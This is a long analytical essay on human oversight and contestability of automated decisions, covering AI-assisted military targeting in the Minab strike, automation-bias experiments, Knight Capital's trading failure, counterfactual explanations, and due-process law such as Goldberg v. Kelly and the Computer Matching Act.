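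The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base, and the military's target database still listed the site as a naval base. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

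In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials therefore blame people, not AI. They say reviewers would normally have looked over such a target one or two days before the strike. But the reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. On this account, they had far more than 20 seconds but lacked independent information. Albergotti adds that software might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search turned up the school.

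The Pentagon's own inquiry apparently puts more weight on speed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, lists compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures, along with the outdated record. The full findings are not public, and it is unclear whether anyone did an optional check of the intelligence's accuracy. The available evidence doesn't show that software chose the school by itself, and the head of US Central Command says people made the final decisions.

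Each target might get very little human attention. In a clip shown in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. By his figures, and assuming 40-hour weeks, the work per target fell from at least 52 hours to 2.4 minutes. Sankar presented this as an achievement. The figures are only a rough guide, because he is selling the product and other people may also have checked the targets.

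*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the number of targets had reached 13,000 by the end of the war's first month, and that former officials are concerned the people involved may be unable to keep up. Critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm, although faster targeting could in principle leave more time for protecting civilians.

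### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a German experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms along with ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced readers gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. All the readers could see the mammograms themselves, so independent information and training helped but did not eliminate the bias.

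Training reviewers about AI may not stop them from accepting its errors. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others. The trial was small, and the doctors might have been more careful with real patients.

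Officials don't always defer to machines more than to people. In three Dutch experiments on renewing teachers' contracts, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

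That explanation is plausible but untested, and a larger study found less vigilance. In 2025, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reported an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The professionals were as likely to follow hiring and lending advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

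Software that rarely makes mistakes can also make a reviewer worse at spotting them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. An official who has just approved 99 correct suspensions is in a similar position when she gets to Marta's. Adding wrong cases to her queue on purpose may therefore help her stay alert, as well as measure how well she spots errors.

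A reviewer can add mistakes too. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and she catches a share *d* of its errors but wrongly overrules a share *u* of its correct decisions, the error rate after review is

*e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *u*.

If software gets 10 per cent of decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those errors but wrongly overturns 6 per cent of the correct decisions, the final error rate is 10.4 per cent, slightly worse than the software alone. *Supervising Automated Decisions* describes a 1943 Minnesota study that shows how this can happen. Counsellors interviewed 162 new students and had far more information than a formula that used only school rank and a test score, but they predicted the students' grades slightly less accurately.

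Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gap was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. People with AI still did much better than people without it. Where people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination tended to beat both, so a reviewer is most useful where she has knowledge that the software lacks.

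This seems to have been true at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault gave the staff wrong risk scores for some families. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records. In a later study of the same county, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that staff also reduced the gap between black and white children's rates of referral for investigation, from 20 per cent under the algorithm alone to 9 per cent.

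Evidence from courts is also encouraging. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly decided whether a judge would see a risk assessment before setting bail. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made decisions worse. This suggests that an office can't assume its software is better than its staff. It doesn't contradict Kleinberg's New York results, since the tools and the courts were different.

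The order of work may also matter. In an online experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that participants relied less on wrong advice when they had to think first, for example by giving their own answer before seeing the AI's, but they liked these designs least. Marta's official could note what the payroll record shows before seeing the software's recommendation, though she may not have time for this in a busy office.

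Ben Green, a technology-policy scholar, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. He would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before using the system. The hotline suggests he is somewhat too pessimistic about reviewers, but it also supports his proposal, because only a test can show whether an office's reviewers are more like the hotline's staff or Cigna's doctors.

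### Blame without control

Weizenbaum worried that no human would be responsible for what computers decided. A nominal reviewer creates the opposite problem, because she is responsible for something she barely controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation.

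In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in, but she was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

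Vasquez was partly to blame, and investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. But they also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that comes from watching a machine that rarely needs help. Research that Wagner cites found that drivers take about 10 seconds to regain basic control from an automated car and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control. A company that relies on a bored person to react within five seconds should expect that person to fail some of the time.

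If Marta's caseworker has 84 seconds per case and the letter carries the caseworker's name, the office can discipline the caseworker when the tribunal finds the mistake, then carry on as before. Wagner thinks people should be liable in proportion to the control they have. He points to European aviation rules that say companies should not punish front-line staff for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but may punish gross negligence. A similar rule for benefit offices would direct attention to the manager who decided on 84 seconds. It might also make caseworkers more willing to report errors, although some could become less careful.

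### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Sometimes even a well-informed expert with full authority is too slow. Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares until 1 August 2012. A 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes what happened:

1. In late July, Knight installed new trading software on its servers. A technician forgot one of the eight.
2. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, so it was still on the eighth server.
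3. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not tested Power Peg again. If anyone turned it on, it would keep trading without stopping.
4. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
5. The market opened at 9:30. Customers' orders reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg.
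6. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders reaching those servers then set off Power Peg too.
7. After about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million.

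The loss averaged about $170,000 a second, so Knight would have lost $51 million while an engineer spent five minutes working out what was wrong. Knight's staff had the authority to stop trading and no reason to defer to the machine. But they didn't understand the fault in time, and acting quickly without understanding it made things worse. Wiener had worried about this kind of gap between the speed of a machine and the speed of human criticism.

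Speed was only part of the problem. A useful review had to happen before the software started trading, and Knight had time for one. The first emails arrived 89 minutes before the market opened, and the firm could have checked all eight servers days earlier.

### Limits set in advance

Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but it had not connected the limit to anything that would block further orders. Over the 45 minutes, Knight's positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. An automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the trading almost at once, before anybody knew what was wrong.

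A limit of this kind had worked in financial markets two years earlier. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes. A sudden fall in an important futures contract triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, after which the price stabilised and began to recover. The pause was too short for anyone to investigate the fall, but it gave buyers a chance to return.

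A benefit office could set several such limits:

- It could cap the number of suspensions a day at what its reviewers can properly handle.
- It could wait for the results of a small first batch before opening more cases. If HMRC had waited for replies to its first 2,000 letters, it would have found the problem before most families were affected.
- It could stop automatically if reviewers or tribunals overturn more than a set share of decisions.

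Armies could do something similar. A rule blocking any target whose satellite pictures were more than a year old might have delayed the strike on Minab, where the pictures were seven years old, according to the New York Times. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would take effect only after a first disaster, but it could prevent a second.

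Limits have their own weaknesses. Someone has to think of the right quantity to limit, and Knight's managers hadn't imagined a server that would never stop buying. If a limit is too tight, it will interrupt harmless work, and people will be tempted to switch it off. Uber had disabled its car's emergency braking partly to avoid erratic driving. A cap on numbers also doesn't help a person wrongly included below it, as Marta could be on a day with only 50 suspensions.

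Marta would be safer if the office kept paying her until an official had checked the earnings, because a shortage of reviewers would then cost the office money rather than cause her to lose the flat.

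## Does an explanation let a person contest a decision?

If the official misses the mistake, Marta has to find it herself. An explanation is supposed to help her, but even a true, clear and prompt one can be useless to her if it was written for another purpose.

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes an explanation can serve. It can justify using a model at all, for instance by showing that the model predicts well across the whole population. This is work for experts, and the developers and the office bear the burden of proof. An explanation can also give a person recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision next time, or help her contest the decision she already has.

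Advice on how to get approved next time assumes that the refusal was right, so an office has little reason to withhold it. Someone who contests a refusal suspects that it was wrong and has to find the error herself. The office may prefer that she never finds it, because it could then lose money and trust.

### The smallest change that flips the answer

The standard way to explain a model's decision to the person it affects is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned €4,000 more". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to compute such sentences without revealing how the model works. A program starts from the applicant's data and searches for the nearest data that would have got a different answer:

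min over *x*′, max over *λ*: *λ* × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

- *x* is the applicant's data as the lender holds them, including any mistakes.
- *x*′ is an altered version of those data.
- *f* is the model, which stays fixed during the search.
- *y*′ is the output the applicant wanted, such as a score just high enough for approval.
- *d* measures how far *x*′ is from *x*.
- *λ* sets how heavily a miss counts. The program finds the best *x*′, raises *λ* and tries again until the output is close enough to *y*′.

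Somebody has to choose *d*, because a change of €1,000 in income and a change of one year in age have no common unit. Wachter and her co-authors suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that input:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

Here *k* stands for each input in turn, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input *k*. If five applicants earn 24, 28, 32, 40 and 90 thousand euros, the median is 32. Their distances from it are 8, 4, 0, 8 and 58, and the median of those is 8, so one very high earner hardly affects the result. Explanations found with this measure also tend to change only a few inputs, which keeps them short.

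A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical explanations. The three researchers trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3 would have needed for an average prediction. When the distance measure ignored the spread of each input, the answer included a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. After they adjusted for spread, the answer was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

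### The debt nobody mentioned

Suppose Daniel applies for a loan. The lender calculates

score = income − 0.5 × debt,

in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 30. Daniel earns €32,000 and owes nothing, so he should score 32. But his file contains a €12,000 debt that belongs to another man with the same name. His score comes out at 32 − 6 = 26, and the lender turns him down.

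At least two counterfactual explanations are true:

- If he had earned €4,000 more, he would have scored 36 − 6 = 30.
- If he had owed €8,000 less, he would have scored 32 − 2 = 30.

Suppose the median absolute deviation is €8,000 for income and €4,000 for debt. The change in income then has a distance of 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 and the change in debt a distance of 8 ÷ 4 = 2, so the program reports the change in income, which has the smaller distance. Daniel knows what he earns and sees nothing wrong. He might take a weekend job, get the loan a year later and never learn about the false debt. He would have spotted the error immediately if he had been given the sentence about owing less, because he has no debts to reduce.

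If other applicants' debts had varied more, with a deviation of €20,000, the change in debt would have had a distance of only 0.4, and the program would have reported that change instead. Whether Daniel discovers the error therefore depends on how much other applicants' debts vary.

Huang and Grote give a similar example, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. They point out that such errors are more or less random, so nobody can choose in advance the counterfactual that will reveal them. They propose that the bank show people their records and ask whether the records are correct, which in Daniel's case would have required only two numbers.

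### What a counterfactual can expose

Counterfactuals are much better at exposing discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is strong evidence for a complaint, even though the applicant can't use it as advice. Most of the inputs an employer may not use are traits that people can't change, so a program that generates only practical advice will leave out counterfactuals about them.

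A counterfactual explanation that doesn't mention race also doesn't show that the model ignored race. In the law-school example, Wachter and colleagues found that the counterfactuals for black students changed their race while those for white students did not, although the same model made the predictions for both groups.

Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With *n* forbidden characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 3 for two characteristics and 31 for five. An office that has to report only one explanation can pick whichever true one causes it the least trouble. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

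Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after personality tests, would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered his score and had little to do with the job. He had reports from earlier jobs to support him, but another applicant could receive the same explanation and have no evidence to add.

A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is vegan. This reasoning is often sensible, because vegan diets can be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Only someone who knows about iron, anaemia and thalassaemia could see from the counterfactual explanation where the model went wrong.

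### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to ask the model a limited number of their own counterfactual questions. Behm could have asked about his test score and then about his race, instead of being told that a PhD would have got him the job. A caseworker would help, because people often don't know which facts about themselves matter. The number of questions is limited because enough answers could let somebody copy the model or work out private information.

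Daniel's best first query may be simply to enter his true details and see whether the model approves them. If it does, something in his file must be wrong. This single query can catch any factual error that changed the result, without Daniel having to guess what the error is, provided the lender has kept the version of the model that refused him. With a language model, he would have to repeat the test because its answers can vary by chance, but he wouldn't have to trust the reasons it writes.

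### What should overturn a decision?

Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to trigger a review. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what should get the decision reversed under the decision-maker's own standards.

Let *x* be the true facts about an applicant and *x̃* the facts on file. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that an applicant with facts *x* repays, *p̂* the model's estimate of *p*, and *τ* the lowest probability the lender accepts. The lender approves when *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*. The paper calls a refusal "epistemically contestable" if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, because the refusal is then wrong by the lender's own standard. It calls a refusal "normatively contestable" if this applicant would have repaid, whatever the value of *p*(*x*). The second complaint is stronger, but nobody can observe whether the applicant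 would repay at the time the lender decides.

Counterfactuals establish neither. The researchers trained a model on German credit data and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. If two such similar requests deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval rather than the refusal. The explanation therefore proves only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case. The paper proves comparable limits for two other popular methods, LIME, which estimates how each input raises or lowers the score in similar cases, and Anchors, which looks for conditions that almost always produce the same decision in similar cases.

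The example comes from a bad model. It classified 68 per cent of applicants correctly, while calling all of them good risks would have been correct for 70 per cent. But the same logic holds for better models, and an oddity like this would probably still be enough for the review that Huang and Grote have in mind.

Freiesleben and colleagues find three kinds of evidence that can be enough to reverse a decision. The simplest is proof that the decision relied on a wrong fact. If Daniel proves that he has no debt, and the model would have approved him without any, the lender can't defend the refusal without rejecting its own model.

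The paper also includes challenges based on evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating, for example, can produce her drafts or the version history of her essay. The paper proves that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the decision-maker uses all of it as well as possible. But a model with no field for drafts can't weigh them, so a person has to. The Arkansas amputee whose form had no box for a missing foot needed to make this kind of challenge.

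The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models, which the paper calls predictive multiplicity. Developers could usually have trained many models that are about as accurate as the one they chose and differ only in details such as the random numbers at the start of training. Suppose 60 out of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 40 approve her. If she should be refused, 40 of the models are wrong, and if she should be approved, 60 are. So a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her:

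chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse).

Disagreement among models seems a weaker reason to reverse a decision than a wrong fact. It shows that the decision was fragile but not which answer is correct, a criticism the paper also makes of counterfactuals. In this example, refusal is still more likely to be correct, but the disagreement is a good reason to give the case to a person. Agreement is weak evidence too, because 100 models that learned from the same biased records may all make the same mistake.

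This account holds decision-makers only to their own standards, so it gives people no way to contest a bad rule that an office has applied correctly. A Dutch parent who had to repay €10,000 because she really had underpaid her nursery by €100 could not have shown that the office broke its own standards. The paper accepts that people may also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but it leaves those grounds aside.

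### Who wins with evidence and without it

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026), an independent researcher, compared 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 to see whether explanations or evidence helped people win. The cases came from legal databases, regulators' enforcement records, academic surveys, and journalists' and campaigners' collections. Stewart included only cases in which software played a real part in an adverse decision and somebody formally challenged the decision. Stewart counted a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000 as a success.

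| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Success rate in finished cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Explanations seemed to make little difference. People with access to evidence won about as often with no explanation as with a detailed one. In four cases people had a detailed explanation but no evidence, and they lost all four.

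Stewart says these figures can't show that evidence wins cases. Lawyers avoid claims they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily for strong claims, and companies often settle when they have damaging documents to hand over. Also, in borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the software, and no access if their claims stayed general. A strong claim could therefore count as access to evidence.

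There were also only 11 finished cases without access, so one more win would have doubled the success rate to 18 per cent. Even if the 11 were a random sample, one win would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 41 per cent. The top of that range is still far below the 93 per cent rate for everyone with full or partial access, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the selection of cases might. Stewart's list attributes three of the failures, all claims against Uber or Lyft, to arbitration, and better evidence about the software would probably not have got them into court.

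The count is uncertain. Stewart did all the coding alone, and another table in the same paper has 13 finished cases without access. A case about LinkedIn's salary estimates appears in the text as having access but in the list as lacking it.

All six failures with full access were cases against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The only success without access came in California in 2021, when public and political pressure ended mass lockouts from unemployment benefits. So evidence was not always sufficient or necessary. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that a better-written refusal letter would help people much in court.

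Stewart would let people test the model without going to court. Anyone who received an adverse decision would have 30 days to ask for access and could then run up to 50 queries. In the paper's example, Maria is 58 and scores 0.42 for an engineering job that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 in a query, her score rises to 0.71. The result wouldn't reverse the rejection, but the employer would have to justify the difference. If the employer had not kept the version of the model that rejected her, the presumption would be in her favour.

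### Gaming, secrets and overload

The usual objection to disclosure is that people will game the system. Some of what offices call gaming is harmless. If Ines learns about the €600 limit and turns down a shift, she is following the rule, and a borrower who pays off a real debt has become a safer borrower. Gaming is harmful when people can change an input without changing what it stands for, for example by copying the right keywords into a CV, or when a fraudster learns which claims will escape a check. Huang and Grote add that better-off people are usually best placed to do this, so disclosure could widen inequalities.

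Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a complicated model. That is plausible, but the limit does little to protect a simple one. Because the proposed interface would return scores, a user could recover the formula used by Daniel's lender from three queries, one for the starting value and one for each input. A formula that adds up *k* weighted inputs takes *k* + 1 queries, so 50 would be enough for 49 inputs. Returning only "approved" or "refused" would make recovering the formula slower.

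Stewart also points out that Americans have tested landlords for discrimination since 1968 by sending pairs of similar applicants, without the gaming that critics feared. But those testers learn whether a landlord discriminates, which doesn't give them a formula to exploit. For fraud detection, Stewart would allow testing only through intermediaries such as licensed representatives, which seems sensible. Companies could also cheat by making the model behave better during tests than in real use, so regulators would need to run surprise checks.

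A single counterfactual reveals little about a trade secret, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues recommended it, but a competitor allowed many queries could copy a simple formula. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals may expose proprietary information, but they question whether an office should automate a decision if it can't give people what they need to contest it. Neither gaming nor secrecy is a good reason to hide a person's own file from them. Telling Daniel that his file records a €12,000 debt doesn't reveal how the lender weighs it.

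Querying is more likely to overload laypeople than counterfactuals, which are easy to read. Few people would know what to do with 50 queries. Stewart suggests a standard set of 10 to 15 that runs on request, a plain-language report, and publicly funded help for harder cases. As a guide to demand, the paper cites about 8 million disputes a year under American credit-reporting law, at $5 to $10 each, or $40 million to $80 million in total. Testing a model with a caseworker's help would presumably cost more per person than checking a credit record.

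### Would any of this arrive in time?

Marta has until day 14, and she needs somebody to restore her payment by then as well as a reason to restore it.

| Remedy | When it could arrive | What would still have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Showing her the facts on file | Before the suspension | She says the earnings aren't hers, and the office corrects them |
| A comparison of equally good models | Before the decision | An official decides the doubtful cases |
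| A counterfactual explanation | With the letter | She spots the error, and the office accepts it |
| Querying the model | Days after she asks | The office or a tribunal acts on the result |
| Evidence the model never considered | When she has collected it | An official reads it and can overrule the software |
| Evidence through a lawsuit | Months or years later | A court rules |

A counterfactual would help Marta more than it would help Daniel. If her office's rule depends only on earnings, any counterfactual has to mention them, and she would see at once that they weren't hers. Comparing models would not help her, because a fixed rule applied to the wrong person's earnings will give the same wrong answer every time.

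Querying the system may not help a person in time. Stewart estimates that testing would take days, but nobody has built the system, and the proposal sets no deadline for the appeal that follows. Marta could have her proof on day 5 and still wait until day 90 for the tribunal. The employer might hire somebody else before Maria can prove that she was denied the interview because of her graduation year.

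People can object while they are still being paid only if they are shown the facts beforehand. Marta's office could send her the earnings figure two weeks before acting on it and ask whether it was right. That would take one letter and no new technology, though it wouldn't protect a claimant who never opened the letter.

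## What can a person do in law before the decision takes effect?

Marta's office could send her the earnings figure two weeks before acting on it, but nothing so far obliges it to. A legal duty would let her keep her flat only if it applied before the office stopped her payment. Robodebt was unlawful from the beginning, yet people paid false debts for years before a court ruled on the method.

The test for each law is therefore whether it operates before or after a decision takes effect. A rule operates before the effect if it bars an office from acting until it has, for example, checked a record, sent a notice with reasons or held a hearing. It operates after the effect if it lets people ask for something once the decision exists, such as an explanation, a review or compensation. A right of that kind can still help in time, but only if the office happens to answer quickly or the harm happens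 to come slowly.

### A hearing before the money stops

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), twenty New York welfare recipients argued that officials had to hear them before cutting off their payments, not just afterwards. The city had recently adopted a procedure that would probably have saved Marta's flat. A caseworker with doubts about a recipient's eligibility had to discuss them with her. If the doubts remained, she got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review, and she could support her request with a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could then ask for a full hearing and got back pay if she won.

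The court decided that this was not enough. Someone wrongly cut off from welfare may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and a person who spends her days looking for food money has little time left to fight the office. State rules promised a full hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more, but officials admitted that they did not keep to those limits. So before it stops welfare payments, an office must now give the recipient:

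- timely notice with detailed reasons;
- a chance to speak to the person who decides and to question any witnesses against her;
- permission to bring a lawyer, though the office need not pay for one;
- an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the original decision, relies only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and gives reasons.

The hearing can be informal, and the court did not require a full record or a long written judgment. It added in a footnote that an office can skip this hearing if it keeps paying until the full one is held.

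Nobody can cross-examine software, but the judges also relied on an older principle that the government must disclose its evidence so that the person has a chance to show it is untrue. Under that principle, Marta would see the earnings record, which she could answer without an expert. The principle is harder to apply to a statistical fraud score, because a claimant who learns that she scored 82 still has no specific fact to disprove. The Houston teachers had this difficulty with their ratings.

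### What George Eldridge lost

Six years later the court refused to extend the same protection to disability insurance in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In March 1972 he reported on a questionnaire that his condition had not improved. The agency got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively found him no longer disabled and gave its reasons. He disputed part of this in writing. His benefits stopped after July, and he sued instead of asking the agency to reconsider.

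By six votes to two, the court held that he had no right to a hearing before the benefits stopped. It said judges should weigh three factors: the person's interest, the risk of error along with how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost. The opinion contains no formula, but the balance amounts to this. An extra safeguard is due when

(*r* − *r*′) × *L* > *C*,

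where *r* is the risk of a wrong decision without the safeguard, *r*′ the risk with it, *L* the loss to a person wrongly cut off, and *C* the cost of the safeguard per case, including payments to ineligible people in the meantime.

Suppose a prior hearing costs €300. If it cuts the risk of error from 10 to 5 per cent and a wrong decision does €8,000 of harm, the hearing is worth 0.05 × 8,000 = €400, so the office must hold it. If it cuts the risk only from 10 to 8 per cent and the harm is €4,000, it is worth €80 and the office need not hold it. The court saw welfare as more like the first case and disability insurance as more like the second. Disability benefits don't depend on being poor, so a wrong decision usually does less harm. Doctors' reports also settle most disability cases, and doctors can put their findings in writing, so speaking in person reduces the risk of error less.

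The estimate of *L* is the weak part. The court accepted that more than a year passed between the end of benefits and a decision after a hearing. In his dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the family was sleeping in one bed. The majority replied, in effect, that procedures have to suit typical cases rather than exceptions. That is reasonable for an office that can't know in advance who the exceptions are, but a balance that is right on average can still lead to someone losing their home.

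The error rate was just as uncertain. Depending on what they counted, the two sides put the share of decisions reversed between 3.3 and 58.6 per cent. The lower figure covers all decisions, so it treats every decision that nobody appealed as correct. The higher one covers only appeals against decisions the agency had already reconsidered. The agency held new medical examinations in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of appealed cases, so some of the reversals rested on evidence that the first official never had. The judges were right not to rely much on either number.

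Software changes the arithmetic, because one check can protect everyone whose case goes through the same program. If a safeguard costs a fixed amount *F* for the whole system and *N* people are affected, the condition becomes

*N* × (*r* − *r*′) × *L* > *F*.

Suppose an office spends €50,000 on checking the code and a sample of files before launch, and the check removes a fault that would have wrongly stopped one payment in 100. If each wrongly stopped payment causes a loss of €2,000, the check prevents €400,000 in losses across 20,000 cases, but only €2,000 across 100 cases. Eldridge's case concerned individual hearings, but the same reasoning supports testing a program that an office will use on thousands of people, even where a hearing for each of them would cost too much.

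Before his payments stopped, Eldridge received a tentative decision with reasons, access to his file and time to reply, so it is a misreading to take *Eldridge* as permission to act first and listen later. If Marta's office had followed even the procedure that Eldridge challenged, she would have seen the other person's earnings in time. But due process doesn't bind private companies, so neither ruling would help someone turned down by a bank or an employer.

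### Thirty days after a data match

Congress has also written a rule for the mistake that led to Marta losing her flat. In 1977 the federal government compared its payroll with the welfare rolls to find employees who were claiming improperly, and such comparisons soon became common. Ortiz (2022) explains in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, a report for Congress, that lawmakers worried the right to due process gave people too little protection when agencies acted on inaccurate data. They passed the act in 1988, and it covers computerised comparisons of records for federal benefit programmes and for federal staff.

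Under the text that govinfo publishes, an agency that finds a mismatch may not stop, reduce or finally deny a payment until it has taken several steps:

1. It must independently verify the information. For income, that includes the amount, whether the person really had it for her own use, and when she had it.
2. It must send her a notice of what it found and tell her that she can contest it.
3. It must then wait for the programme's own response period to end, or for 30 days if the programme has none.

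The first step would have caught the earnings that Marta never had and ruled out Robodebt's averaging of annual income. It also protects people who never open the letter, because the agency has to do the checking whether or not they reply. Most people in the Robodebt pilots didn't reply, and a notice period alone would only have delayed the same outcome for them by a month.

An agency's internal oversight board, called a Data Integrity Board, can waive the verification if the data show only who receives another federal benefit and how much, and are very likely to be accurate. The agency must still send the notice and wait. An agency that supplies records may not hand them over if it has reason to believe that the recipient is breaking these rules.

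The act has large gaps. It covers only citizens and permanent residents, and Ortiz notes that it doesn't apply to matches that use data from outside government, so an agency that buys its data from a company can act sooner. It also exempts some tax, law-enforcement and anti-fraud work. Congress's auditors have found that agencies disagree about which of their matches the act covers, partly because the official guidance is unclear. Even so, the act, now nearly forty years old, is the clearest example of a law that requires an office to check a computer's finding before using it.

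### California's notice before use

According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), California's privacy regulator finalised rules for private companies in July 2025, and the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. These duties cover significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs and health care, in which software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement.

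A company must tell people before it uses such software on them and explain how it works. People can generally opt out, but for most decisions a company can instead offer an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result. After a decision, people can ask how the software reached it.

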